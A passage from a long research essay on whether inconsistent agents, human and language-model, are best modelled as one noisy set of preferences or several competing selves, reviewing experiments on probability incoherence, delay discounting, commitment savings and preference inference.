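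Evidence from the brain looks more promising, but Aronowitz concludes that it cannot settle the question alone, and that seems right. If neuroscientists found a tidy stored ranking of outcomes, explaining the diner's behaviour by a disposition to sample would be needlessly roundabout. Failing to find one, however, would not refute the structural reading, because nobody expects the brain to contain a written list. To decide whether a pattern of brain activity stores a preference, we need to know what would count as storing one, and ideal theory doesn't specify this. A psychological theory might supply the criterion, for example by counting a ranking as stored if the same brain state guides what the diner orders and recommends to friends, and how disappointed the diner feels when a dish runs out.

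Theoretical virtues such as simplicity and depth help decide between the models in extreme cases. Suppose someone's choices are so erratic that, on a structural model, nearly everything has to sit behind the barrier and almost nothing can get through. This leaves what Aronowitz calls a tiny agent, a decision-maker with little information and little influence on what happens. A hidden ranking that hardly ever affects behaviour explains very little, so the dispositional reading is better. Now suppose someone's choices are almost perfectly consistent. On a dispositional model, the person must take an enormous number of samples for each choice. It is simpler to say that they have a ranking and follow it, so the structural reading is better.

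People who make preference reversals are somewhere in between, and psychologists disagree about where. The kind of error is further evidence. Random noise shrinks as the agent takes more samples, which fits the idea of a barrier that the agent gradually wears away. If the errors instead depend on how the agent samples and persist however many samples it takes, the hidden ranking explains less of the behaviour and the dispositional reading becomes more plausible.

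The same choice of labels arises when people change over time. Someone who comes to love opera at forty may have discovered a taste that was there all along, or may have different values from their younger self. The first description gives the person a single set of aims, some of which they couldn't access at first, while the second is close to a several-selves model. Aronowitz suggests that choosing between such descriptions will require new norms for imperfect agents, perhaps about efficiency, partial coherence or how an agent should learn.

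### How many rankings will fit anything?

A further difficulty with several-selves models is that, with enough selves, they fit any behaviour. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) works out how many rankings this takes when each choice follows one ranking, but the ranking can differ between menus. In an example taken from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a customer orders chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. Two rankings fit these choices, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without.

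With N options, N − 1 rankings are always enough to explain the agent's choices. Let b be an option that the agent does not choose from the full menu. For every other option a, include a ranking with a first and b second. If the agent chooses some a other than b from a menu, the ranking with a first explains it. If the agent chooses b, the menu must lack some option x, because the agent does not choose b from the full menu. The ranking with x first and b second then explains the choice.

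Ten options form 1,013 menus of two or more, and nine rankings will fit any combination of choices from those menus, whereas McGarvey's committee needed 90 members to fit choices from the pairs alone. The noodle menu has three dishes, so two rankings would fit whatever the diner chose. The fit of a two-self model is therefore not evidence that the diner has two selves.

A good fit with few rankings means more when there are many options. Kalai and colleagues prove that, as the number of options N grows, fewer than N − 1 rankings can fit only a shrinking share of the possible choice patterns, and that share tends towards zero. It would therefore be remarkable if two rankings explained someone's choices from every menu drawn from 30 dishes.

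Still, the smallest number of rankings that fits someone's choices can suggest the wrong explanation. Some people always order the second-cheapest wine. With 16 wines, it takes at least four rankings to fit this habit, but one ranking by price and a suspicion that the cheapest wine is undrinkable explain it better. If a voter always picks the median candidate on the left-right spectrum, it takes nearly as many rankings as there are candidates to fit the voter's choices, but the voter may be balancing just two opposed aims. The choices of Luce and Raiffa's customer do fit two rankings, but the customer may have only one set of tastes, since frog's legs on the menu can be a sign that the kitchen is good enough to trust with a steak. The frog's legs would then provide information, as the Lanzhou noodles do.

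Models in which the selves combine their preferences are no easier to test than models in which they take turns. Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, show that even a complete theory of how the selves' preferences combine typically has no testable implications unless it limits the number of selves. They measure irrationality by counting an agent's violations of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the working version, Ambrus and Rozen (2012) show that, under an extra assumption about the scale of the selves' utilities, five selves per violation are generally enough to explain the agent's choices. Choices with up to about ten violations therefore generally can't refute a theory that allows 50 selves. To test such a theory, researchers need some independent evidence of how many selves there are.

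### Separating aims from biases

Single-agent models have just as much freedom if we can give the agent any bias we like. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward function R, which represents its aims, and a planner p, which turns aims into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and all its biases. Suppose an observer already knows the agent's policy π, and so can predict everything it will do. The observer still has to find the pair for which

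p(R) = π

and any reward function at all belongs to some such pair, because the planner could ignore the aims and produce π regardless.

For example, these four descriptions all fit someone who eats cake whenever there is cake:

| Aim | Planner |
|---|---|
| To be healthy | Plans sensibly but gives in to temptation |
| To do exactly what the policy prescribes | Always takes the act that scores highest now |
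| To avoid doing what the policy prescribes | Always takes the act that scores lowest now |
| None | Produces the policy whatever the aim |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simpler explanations favours the last three pairs rather than ruling them out. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Every pair that fits contains enough information to reconstruct the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The last three pairs add very little to the policy, so they come close to this minimum. The first pair is longer because it has to specify what health is and how temptation works. For any pair that fits, we can also reverse both the aims and the planner to get another that fits equally well and is almost as simple. If the cake eater wants to be healthy and plans imperfectly, for example, their behaviour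 also fits a description of nearly the same length in which they want to be ill.

Program length depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the sensible description could be the shortest. The argument therefore applies only to "reasonable" languages, and defining what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing problem. But it would be strange for a theory of someone's aims to depend on the choice of programming language.

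The ambiguity is harmless if we only want to predict behaviour. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares it to having two physical theories that make the same predictions, so we could use either. Google, for example, fitted a model of travellers' preferences to 110 million trips, and according to Rawat and Rust its recommendations improved the quality of routes by 16 to 24 per cent. The ambiguity matters when we want to help the cake eater, because someone who wants to be healthy and someone who wants to be ill need opposite kinds of help. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to make assumptions about what counts as a bias, and that people must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree on who is behaving irrationally.

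Restricting the biases in advance makes a single-agent model testable. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) does this for a Bayesian agent that chooses how much information to gather when attention is costly. The test uses two sets of inequalities. Within each situation, the agent must not be able to gain by always replacing one act with another. Across situations, it must not be able to gain by swapping its patterns of attention. An agent's choices fit the model if and only if some utilities and attention costs satisfy all the inequalities. Behaviour can therefore refute this model, but choices that pass the test usually fit a range of utilities.

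Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, restrict the biases differently: they assume that the agent starts badly and improves with practice. They prove that some methods can then learn about the agent's aims with guaranteed accuracy, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible. Even a perfectly rational agent's behaviour does not uniquely determine its aims, because several reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal.

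### Observations that could separate the models

An agent that pays to restrict its later choices may have a second self, or it may be a single agent that makes random mistakes. Suppose a single agent will choose tonight between options worth 10 and 6, and expects to pick the wrong one a fifth of the time. The choice is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2, so this morning it would pay up to 0.8 to have the worse option removed. If the agent reliably paid in the evening to get that option back, much as Ulysses begs the crew to untie him, random mistakes would not explain it. This behaviour would suggest a conflict between what the agent wants at different times, but it would fit a single agent with present bias as well as a succession of selves.

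We can learn more by looking at which options people pay to remove. Gul and Pesendorfer's tempted agent would pay in the morning to keep the hamburger off the menu even if it was going to order the vegetarian dish anyway, and so would Fudenberg and Levine's long-run self. Strotz's agent would not, because its lunchtime self would order the same thing either way. Seeing someone make this payment can therefore rule out Strotz's several-selves model but not Fudenberg and Levine's.

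Decoys allow a similar test. The agent that Howes and colleagues describe has no reason to pay to keep the Lanzhou noodles off the menu, because they help it estimate what it will enjoy. But if the Lanzhou noodles put a different self in charge, one that ranks Xi'an noodles above eggplant, then the self that prefers eggplant would gain by keeping the Lanzhou noodles off the menu, and might pay to do so.

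Bargaining between motives should also have observable effects on behaviour. Ainslie complains in *"Eyes Open" Self Control* that economists' models of self-control leave out how motives interact while the temptation is present. If people hold out because today's choice sets a precedent, as he argues, then convincing them that today is a special exception should make them give in. A model based only on rewards and delays would predict no change, because those would stay the same.

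However, a single agent that treats its own choices as evidence about its future conduct might behave in the same way. Information avoidance may be a better test of whether there are two parties. An expected-utility maximiser with one stable set of aims has no reason to pay to avoid free information, unless it dislikes knowing it. One of two rival selves might pay to avoid information that would strengthen the other.

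A third approach is to change only one part of the agent. In the model by Howes and colleagues, reversals become more common as the calculation gets noisier and disappear when it is exact. They become less common as the comparisons between features get less reliable. So printing the expected value beside each gamble should remove reversals, while making the probabilities harder to compare should reduce them. If a decoy works by calling up a different ranking, there is no obvious reason to expect either result. Differences between people offer a related test. Hao and Lewis (2024) model how individuals rank the options' attributes, and find that these rankings partly explain why some people's choices reverse more than others'.

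The same method can separate the group at the levers from the indifferent agent. With the same voting probabilities, removing the member who favours the first lever would leave the group pulling that lever 10 per cent of the time and each of the others 45 per cent. An agent with no preferences has no comparable part to remove. With a person, we might satisfy one motive, for example by providing a meal, and see how their other choices change. But a single agent that wanted food, company and rest would also respond to the meal, so this would reveal separate wants without showing that they belong to separate selves. To show that, we would need to see one part act to protect its influence over the others.

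None of these interventions would settle the dispute about the diner, because both readings use the same mathematics. Printing the expected values would end the reversals on either reading. On the structural reading, the printed values would help the agent see what it already preferred, while on the dispositional reading, they would change its preferences.

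## What do experiments on people and language models show?

Experiments on behaviour can distinguish between models of inconsistency only if the models predict different behaviour, as many do. If an agent has one coherent state plus noise, its errors should follow a pattern set by the noise, whereas the answers of an agent with separate parts should change with whatever activates each part.

### Errors that cancel

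Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, start from a simple picture of memory. To judge how likely rain is, a person goes through remembered days and counts the rainy ones, but misreads each day with a small probability d. If an error-free count would give P(A), the average answer is

(1 − d)P(A) + d(1 − P(A)) = P(A) + d − 2dP(A)

One might expect noise to leave the average unchanged, but this noise pulls answers towards 0.5. Most days lack a rare event, so there are more chances to count it wrongly than to miss it. Here is the effect on someone with coherent underlying credences when d is 0.1:

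| Claim | Underlying credence | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.3 | 0.34 |
| Wind | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Rain and wind | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Rain or wind | 0.7 | 0.66 |
| Wind without rain | 0.4 | 0.42 |

The average answers are incoherent. The answers for "rain" and "wind without rain" should add up to the answer for "rain or wind", but they come to 0.76 instead of 0.66. Another combination comes out exactly right:

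rain + wind − (rain and wind) − (rain or wind) = 0.34 + 0.50 − 0.18 − 0.66 = 0

The noise shrinks every credence by the same factor and then adds d. If a combination adds as many credences as it subtracts, the d terms cancel. If it adds one more than it subtracts, d remains, and if it adds two more, 2d remains.

In the first experiment, 83 people estimated the probability of Irish weather such as "cloudy", "cloudy and cold" and "cloudy or cold". In 49 per cent of cases they rated "A and B" as more probable than one of its parts, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. Yet when their estimates for "A and B" and "A or B" were subtracted from those for A and B separately, the result averaged 0.66 on a 100-point scale, very close to the 0 that coherence requires. In the second experiment, with 66 people, four combinations of estimates that should equal the noise rate, d, had similar averages,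 and two that should equal 2d had averages about twice as large. People whose answers implied more noise also committed the conjunction fallacy more often, with a correlation of 0.57.

Random error can explain the fallacy because it sometimes pushes the answer for "A and B" above the answer for A. If both answers are equally noisy, this should happen at most half the time. But in some versions of the best-known test, which describes a woman called Linda, over 80 per cent of participants thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Costello and Watts attribute the excess to features of that task, and cite better-controlled experiments in which the fallacy rate was between 10 and 50 per cent.

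The cancellation was less complete in the second experiment. The balanced combination above averaged −3.90 and another balanced one averaged 3.82. Costello and Watts report an average of −0.01 for the two together, but pooling opposite errors doesn't remove them. If the 594 values behind each average were independent, both averages would be more than three standard errors from zero. The true significance is probably lower, because each person supplied nine of the values. The correlation of 0.57 partly reflects how the two measures are calculated, since a high answer for "A and B" raises both the estimate of noise and the number of fallacies.

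Even so, the results favour noise around one state over a separate rule of thumb for each kind of question, since there is no reason to expect the errors of unrelated rules to nearly cancel. The results are weaker evidence against fragmented beliefs. Suppose someone has two coherent bodies of belief about the weather, and each question activates one of them at random. Their average answers would still be coherent, because an average of two coherent sets of credences is coherent, so the balanced combinations would still come to zero. The experiments count only against fragments that are activated by particular kinds of question, such as one for "and" questions and another for "or" questions.

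### Three routes to the same answers

A rival model called the Bayesian Sampler, which Zhu and Griffiths (2024) describe in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, does without misreading. People draw a few samples from memory and treat them cautiously, because small samples can mislead. For example, someone might recall eight days and add one imaginary rainy day and one imaginary dry day. If none of the eight was rainy, they answer 0.1 instead of 0. Their average answer is

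(8P(A) + 1)/10 = 0.8P(A) + 0.1

which gives exactly the numbers in the table.

Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and colleagues (2021), in *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference*, suggest another mechanism. Their imaginary observer infers a coin's chance of heads from a series of flips, but precise beliefs are costly to hold. After each flip, the observer chooses the belief that minimises

distance from the Bayesian answer + λ × cost of the belief

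where λ is the importance of the cost. The result is that old evidence fades, with each flip losing weight by a factor of 1/(1 + λ) whenever a new one arrives. If λ is 1/8, the observer never has more than eight flips' worth of evidence, however long the series. Starting from a flat prior, the observer's average estimate in the long run is once again 0.8P(A) + 0.1.

The three mechanisms differ in how the answers vary around these averages:

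| Mechanism | Setting that gives the averages above | How answers vary |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading memories | d = 0.1 | Equally for all events |
| Sampling with caution | Eight samples, two imaginary days | Most for probabilities near 0.5 |
| Costly precision | λ = 1/8 | With the order of the evidence, since recent flips count more |

Zhu and Griffiths report that when people judge the same event repeatedly, their answers vary most for probabilities near 0.5. This fits the Bayesian Sampler. Costello and Watts's noise model predicts equal variation at all probabilities, but it assumes that people go through their whole memory each time. If people misread a random sample of memories instead, their answers will also vary most near 0.5. So the finding counts against the whole-memory version of the noise model, but not against noise models in general.

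A different penalty can produce the opposite bias. Prat-Carrabin and colleagues also consider an observer who is penalised for believing that the world is unpredictable. If λ is 0.5 and a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, this observer's estimate settles at about 68 per cent. If λ is above 1, even a fair coin seems biased, and the observer's opinion can switch from one side to the other as the share of heads crosses 50 per cent. Prat-Carrabin and colleagues do not claim that people reason this way, so their results support neither kind of model as a description of people. But the results show that one mind with one body of evidence can have steady biases in either direction, and can even reverse its opinion, so such errors alone are not evidence of separate parts.

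### Supposing and learning

People's conditional credences depart from the ratio formula, and also from the credences they form after learning the evidence.

In *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability*, Zhao, Shah and Osherson (2009) tested whether people work out their credence in A given B by the formula, dividing their credence in "A and B" by their credence in B. They showed participants brief scenes made up of shapes and asked for various probabilities. Ratios calculated from participants' other answers did not predict their stated conditional credences well. The stated credences were also closer to the true proportions than the ratios were.

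Noise around one state could produce this result. In the weather example, the underlying credence in rain given wind is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, while dividing the noisy answers gives 0.18/0.50 = 0.36. But if the person recalled only windy days and misread them at the same rate, their average answer would be 0.26, which is much closer to 0.2. This extends Costello and Watts's model, which they do not apply to conditional probabilities.

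In *Updating*, Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012) compared learning something with supposing it. Students saw a deck of 20 cards, each with a dog or a duck and a green or yellow square, and then drew a card face down. One group learned one feature of the card, for example that its square was green, and estimated the probability of the other feature. A second group made the same kind of estimate but only supposed the first feature. The learners' estimates differed from the true proportions by 0.09 on average, and the supposers' by 0.16. With new decks and new students, the differences were 0.13 and 0.21.

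In a third experiment, students estimated the probability that Bill Clinton had won a particular state in the 1992 US election, given that he had won another, or that he had lost one, given that he had lost another:

| What students did with the first result | Average credence | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Learned it | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Supposed it | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Did not consider it | 0.51 | 0.29 |

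The students' credences barely changed when they supposed the first result, but rose a good deal when they learned it. Students who supposed it were no more accurate than someone who always answers 0.5, whose squared error would be 0.25. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people may be unable to imagine what believing the supposition would be like. If so, people are also poor at predicting how they will respond to evidence, which limits how much we can infer about their later beliefs from a rule about their plans.

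Each student in these experiments was in only one group, so no individual gave two conflicting answers, and the results don't show that anyone has a divided mind. A stronger pull towards 0.5 among the supposers doesn't fully explain the results, because in the first card experiment their answers were further from 0.5 than the learners'. The results fit a single state to which people have less access when they are only supposing, but the experiments don't test that explanation against one based on fragments.

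### One valuation system or two?

If an impatient self and a patient self compete, they might depend on different parts of the brain. In a study published in 2004, the neuroscientist Samuel McClure and colleagues tested this idea by scanning the brains of 14 people as they chose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. The payments ranged from $5 to $40 and were due anywhere from the same day to six weeks later. At the end, each participant received one of the payments they had chosen.

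Some brain areas, including the ventral striatum and medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one of the payments was available that day. Areas in the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were active whatever the delay, and more active when the choice was difficult. When people chose the later payment over one available that day, the second set was more active than the first. McClure and colleagues linked the first set to β, the extra weight on the present in beta-delta discounting, and the second to δ, the steady discounting of delay.

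The first result could also come from brain areas that track value. People value money more if they can have it today, so these areas would be more active when it is available today. In *An "as soon as possible" effect in human intertemporal decision making*, Kable and Glimcher (2010) found that activity in a small number of areas followed the value people placed on both immediate and delayed rewards. They propose that these areas are a common pathway through which values guide all such choices.

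Kable and Glimcher's behavioural results also challenge the usual account of present bias, in which an agent may prefer 10 units today to 15 tomorrow, but 15 in thirty-one days to 10 in thirty. They propose that people discount a reward according to how much later it comes than the soonest reward on offer, rather than how far it is from now. In their model, the extra day therefore reduces the value of the 15 equally in both choices. If it reduces the 15 to 7.5, the agent takes the 10 both times and never reverses its plan, so its earlier and later selves don't conflict. Glimcher, Kable and Louie, in *Neuroeconomic Studies of Impulsivity*, gave ten people between 576 and 720 choices each, and found that their behaviour departed from models of inner conflict as well as from the standard theory.

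These were small studies, but there is now much more evidence. Lakhani, Souther and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of neural systems underlying delay discounting*, combined 80 brain-imaging studies with 3,235 participants. Kable is one of the authors. If separate systems drive impulsive and patient choices, comparing brain activity during the two kinds of choice should reveal them. It did not do so reliably:

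- For impulsive choices, the 14 studies that reported locations agreed only on one small area, outside the expected network.
- For patient choices, 24 studies agreed mainly on an area that controls movement. Most of the studies behind this result had participants choose the later reward with their middle finger and the earlier one with their index finger.
- Another 20 studies had found nothing significant for impulsive choices and 15 had found nothing for patient ones. The method does not count such null results.

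The value of the delayed reward, by contrast, had a consistent effect. Of the 24 studies that examined it, 15 reported a peak of activity near the same point in the striatum, and only two other studies had found nothing. Lakhani and colleagues confirmed McClure's group's finding that an immediate reward engages part of the medial prefrontal cortex, but this area overlaps with those that track value. An earlier meta-analysis, which used 3 to 13 experiments for each comparison, had supported separate systems for the two kinds of choice.

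Averaging brain activity by location can miss information that is spread across many small areas. Ye and Wang (2023), in *Multivariate analysis differentiates intertemporal choices in both value and cognitive control network*, instead analysed patterns of activity and found that those in both the value and cognitive control networks differed between choices about delay. This suggests that areas involved in cognitive control contribute to the decision, but not that they represent different preferences from the areas that track value.

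The imaging evidence therefore favours a single scale of value over competing impulsive and patient systems. It counts against several-selves models only if they give each self its own valuation system in the brain. Fudenberg and Levine's model does not require separate systems, because its long-run and short-run selves agree about the value of the present outcome.

### Paying to restrain a later self

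In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) tested whether people would choose to lock their savings away, which they would have little reason to do if they never reversed their plans. They worked with the Green Bank of Caraga, a rural bank in the Philippines, to survey 1,777 current and former clients and then offer a new savings account to 710 of them, chosen at random. Clients could not withdraw from it until they reached a date or savings target they had chosen in advance, except in emergencies such as illness. It paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary account, so the interest rate gave clients no reason to accept the restriction.

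Of the 710 clients, 202 (28 per cent) opened an account, with 140 choosing a date and 62 an amount. In addition, 167 paid a small fee for a locked savings box to which only the bank had the key. After twelve months, average savings had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group assigned to receive the offer than in the control group. This difference was 81 per cent of what the group assigned the offer had saved before.

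The survey had asked clients to choose between hypothetical sums of money at different dates. Women who were more impatient about the present than about the future were more likely to open an account. The pattern among men was similar but not statistically significant. Ashraf and colleagues argue that this is evidence against explaining such reversals as careless survey answers or as greater uncertainty about the future, because neither would make anyone want a restriction.

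People who expect to make random mistakes could also want a restriction, but that would not explain why the women whose answers showed present bias were the most likely to want the account. The trial is therefore better evidence of a systematic conflict than of random mistakes. It doesn't show that the conflict is between selves, because, as Ashraf and colleagues acknowledge, Gul and Pesendorfer's single tempted agent would also want the account.

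A commitment account may restrain someone other than the saver. *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, a summary by the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), reports that being offered a commitment account led married women with little bargaining power at home to spend 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances. Some of them may have wanted to keep the money from their husbands rather than from their future selves. IPA's *When Commitment Fails* describes a later Philippine trial that compared two kinds of commitment account with an ordinary one. The trial also found high demand for commitment, but demand alone doesn't show whom people are trying to restrain.

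### Incoherent probabilities in language models

Researchers can put the same question to a language model thousands of times, which makes it easier to separate random errors from systematic ones. Zhu and Griffiths questioned four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of LLaMA-2) on 24 pairs of future events, half about the weather in England and half about politics. They combined the answers as Costello and Watts had done. The models' answers followed the human pattern, with averages near zero for combinations that added and subtracted the same number of probabilities, and larger errors for those that added more than they subtracted. The larger models were more coherent, and repeated answers varied most for probabilities near 0.5.

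We would expect this pattern from noise or cautious sampling around one coherent state, but it is weak evidence for such a state because, as Zhu and Griffiths point out, someone who answered 0.5 to every question would produce it too. The balanced combination would be 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and combinations with one or two extra plus signs would be 0.5 and 1. In Costello and Watts's model, answering 0.5 to everything is the extreme case where d is 0.5 and memory is no better than chance. Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian Sampler because other researchers have argued that predicting the next word involves an implicit form of Bayesian inference, but they accept that their data do not distinguish it from the noise model.

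These four models are now several generations old. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability:

P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not-B) × P(not-B)

Suppose a model reads a patient's notes and gives a credence of 0.3 that the patient has an infection, 0.9 that a drug will help if there is an infection, and 0.2 that it will help if there isn't. Its credence that the drug will help should then be 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.41. If it answers 0.55 when asked directly, its credences are incoherent by 0.14.

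The most and least coherent of the seven models differed by a factor of about 4.5. The incoherence that persisted was limited to particular questions and was unrelated to how long the model reasoned. This is more like Dan's large error about a single claim than Cara's small error in every answer. But one body of belief can contain local mistakes, so this does not show that a model has separate bodies of belief.

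Persistent incoherence was also a sign that the model's answer was wrong, so it could help to identify mistakes.

### One utility function or many?

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, makes the best-known case that language models have consistent preferences. The researchers repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, and checked whether a single utility function could fit the answers. They found that the fit was better for more capable models, and concluded that models develop value systems that developers did not program in. On this view, a model has one set of aims, and its remaining inconsistency is mostly noise.

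Some later work supports part of this claim. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses the fact that a language model gives each possible next word or symbol a score before choosing one. If the options on a menu have scores v₁, v₂ and so on, the model chooses option i with probability

exp(vᵢ) / Σ exp(vⱼ)

Economists use the same formula for a person who maximises utility with random variation in taste. For example, if two options have scores of 2 and 1, the model chooses the first 73 per cent of the time. The formula can fit the choices from any single menu, so the test is whether the scores form a consistent pattern across menus. The models' choices were highly transitive, and every model preferred more of a good thing to less. To check the method, the researchers trained an open-source model to have a particular level of risk aversion, then recovered that level from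 its choices on new menus. This worked for two levels.

The same study distinguishes this kind of coherence from the ability to ignore features that should make no economic difference. A model could rank sums of money perfectly and still change its answer if someone relabelled the options.

A language model could also change its answer when it is given a different job. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tested the conclusions of *Utility Engineering* by placing models in five deployment contexts. It first found that the context changed how models ranked countries. It then had models compare 50 outcomes concerning animals, human lives, money and other matters. The researchers asked about each of the 1,225 possible pairs ten times in each order and each context, collecting 122,500 answers per model. For each context, they fitted a separate set of utilities and an amount of noise for each outcome,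 so that random variation would not be mistaken for a change in values.

Pooling data from different contexts could hide a change in a model's preferences. Suppose a model chooses X over Y 90 per cent of the time in one context and 10 per cent in another. It has a clear, slightly noisy preference in each, but if the two are pooled equally, it chooses X half the time and appears indifferent. Shifts like this are evidence against explaining the model's choices as noise around one utility function. They are more like an access table in which each row has its own values. But they are not evidence of rival selves unless the preferences in one context lead the model to limit the influence of those in another. A single set of aims could also favour different answers in different tasks.

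Persistent inconsistency also appears when models judge what someone else wants. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgements about people's preferences among flights, apartments and hotels, such as how much someone would pay for an option. Suppose a model says that a traveller would pay £30 more for hotel A than for B, and £20 more for B than for C. If the traveller has a single utility function, measured in pounds, they should pay £50 more for A than for C. If the model's answers to that comparison scatter around £50, the errors are random and averaging will remove them. If they scatter around £35, averaging won't remove the inconsistency. Ford and colleagues developed statistical tests for departures from the best-fitting utility function, and found large, persistent inconsistencies. This rules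 out simple noise around one utility function, but the models may have been using either a single inconsistent view of the person's preferences or several views that are each consistent.

These utilities also may not describe what a model is trying to achieve. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) notes that Mazeika and colleagues relied on what models say they prefer, and studies choices between real tasks instead. It cites other recent work that compared stated preferences with actual choices and found only moderate coherence. Anthropic has also reported how its models, including Claude 4, Claude Mythos and Claude Opus 4.6, choose between tasks, but *AI Revealed Preferences* objects that these reports cover only five dimensions, such as difficulty and urgency.

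If a utility function represents what motivates a model, the model should try harder when offered an outcome it ranks highly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a gap between what models prefer and how hard they try. In earlier work that it reviews, models' preferences matched their advice about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on their task performance. This kind of evidence does not favour either the view that models have one set of aims with noise or the view that they have several competing sets. A model may rank outcomes consistently when asked about them, yet not be motivated to bring about those it prefers most.

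## How can one tell what an inconsistent agent wants?

People may prefer one thing and do another. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets smoking. They point out that a model could predict this person's behaviour well without identifying what the person values.

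If the smoker's errors are random, they must value the option they choose more often. For someone who smokes on 95 of every 100 occasions, the odds of smoking are 19 to 1. Under the economists' formula for random variation in taste, the utility of smoking is then ln 19, or about 2.9, higher than that of abstaining. On this account, the smoker wants to smoke and abstains by mistake on the other five occasions.

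A present-bias model reverses this. Suppose a cigarette brings 4 units of immediate pleasure and 6 units of later harm, with β at 0.5 and δ at 1. When the person chooses whether to smoke, the cigarette is worth 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 1, so they smoke. The evening before, it is worth 0.5 × (4 − 6) = −1, so they plan to stop. Without the bias, it is worth 4 − 6 = −2.

A two-selves model can use the same numbers. A doer who cares only about the present gains 4 from each cigarette, while a planner who also counts the later harm loses 2. The models disagree about what happens if a friend takes the cigarettes away:

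| Model | What the smoker values | Effect of removing a cigarette |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Smoking | The smoker loses |
| Present bias | Not smoking | The smoker gains 2 |
| Two selves | The planner values not smoking, and the doer values smoking | The planner gains 2 and the doer loses 4 |

Random error can explain some gaps between what people say they want and what they do. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) treats people's choices and their valuations as two noisy measures of the same stable preferences. The two can disagree if one is noisier than the other. But if errors are equally likely in either direction, someone who prefers smoking to not smoking should usually smoke and say that they want to. Such noise does not explain a person who smokes nearly every day and wishes nearly every day that they didn't.

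### Inferring aims and biases together

Evans and colleagues wrote a program that tries to work out an agent's preferences, false beliefs and biases together. The agent walks across a small grid of streets to find lunch. It can go to a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop or either of two branches of a doughnut shop, one of which is on the way to the cafe. Each place gives the agent some utility on arrival and a further amount, possibly negative, one step later. The agent discounts hyperbolically, multiplying utility that is d steps away by 1/(1 + kd).

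Suppose k is 1, the doughnuts are worth 6 on arrival and −4 a step later, and the cafe is worth 2 on arrival and 6 a step later. The agent starts three steps from the doughnuts and five from the cafe. From there, the doughnuts are worth 6/4 − 4/5 = 0.7 and the cafe 2/6 + 6/7 ≈ 1.2, so it sets out for the cafe. At the door of the doughnut shop, with the cafe two steps away, the doughnuts are worth 6 − 4/2 = 4 and the cafe only 2/3 + 6/4 ≈ 2.2. A naive agent goes in, while a sophisticated agent foresees that it would go in and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

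The program infers what the agent wants from the route it takes. It considers many combinations of utilities, beliefs about which places are open, strength of discounting and amount of random error, for agents that are naive, sophisticated or do not discount, and it updates their probabilities after each step. If the agent heads for the cafe but ends up eating doughnuts, it is either very erratic or naive. If it is naive, it must value the cafe more than doughnuts, since it set out for the cafe, but not by enough to walk past the doughnut shop. If the noodle shop is closed, an agent that takes the long route to the cafe may instead have been going for noodles, not knowing the shop was closed.

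In one test, the agent eats doughnuts on two occasions and goes to the cafe on a third. A program that allows only for random error infers that the agent prefers doughnuts. The full program gives a probability of 0.59 that it prefers the cafe, and 54 per cent of 50 human judges also thought it did. These figures are only weak evidence of a match, because one is a probability and the other a share of people, and the 7-point margin of error means the judges may have been evenly split. Still, about half of them rejected the idea that people most value whatever they choose most often.

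The other experiments give clearer support. In one, 120 people who had already seen the agent favour the cafe rated temptation as the best explanation of both the doughnuts and the detour. Another 71 people, without that background, wrote their own explanations and mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The program's three leading explanations matched theirs. But agreement with human judges doesn't prove that the program is right, and Evans and colleagues call for other ways to evaluate such programs.

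### When the assumed bias is wrong

Most programs that infer aims from behaviour assume that an agent's only errors are random. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares this assumption with knowing the agent's actual bias, and finds that the wrong assumption harms inference far more than the biases themselves do. For example, an agent that sees only four steps ahead will take a nearby reward because it can't see a better one further off. A program that assumes random error infers that the distant reward can't be much better. Mistakes about the agent's options can be even worse. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper buys a product in flashy packaging because they can't assess the cheaper one, and a robot infers that they like the packaging. In extreme cases, the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants.

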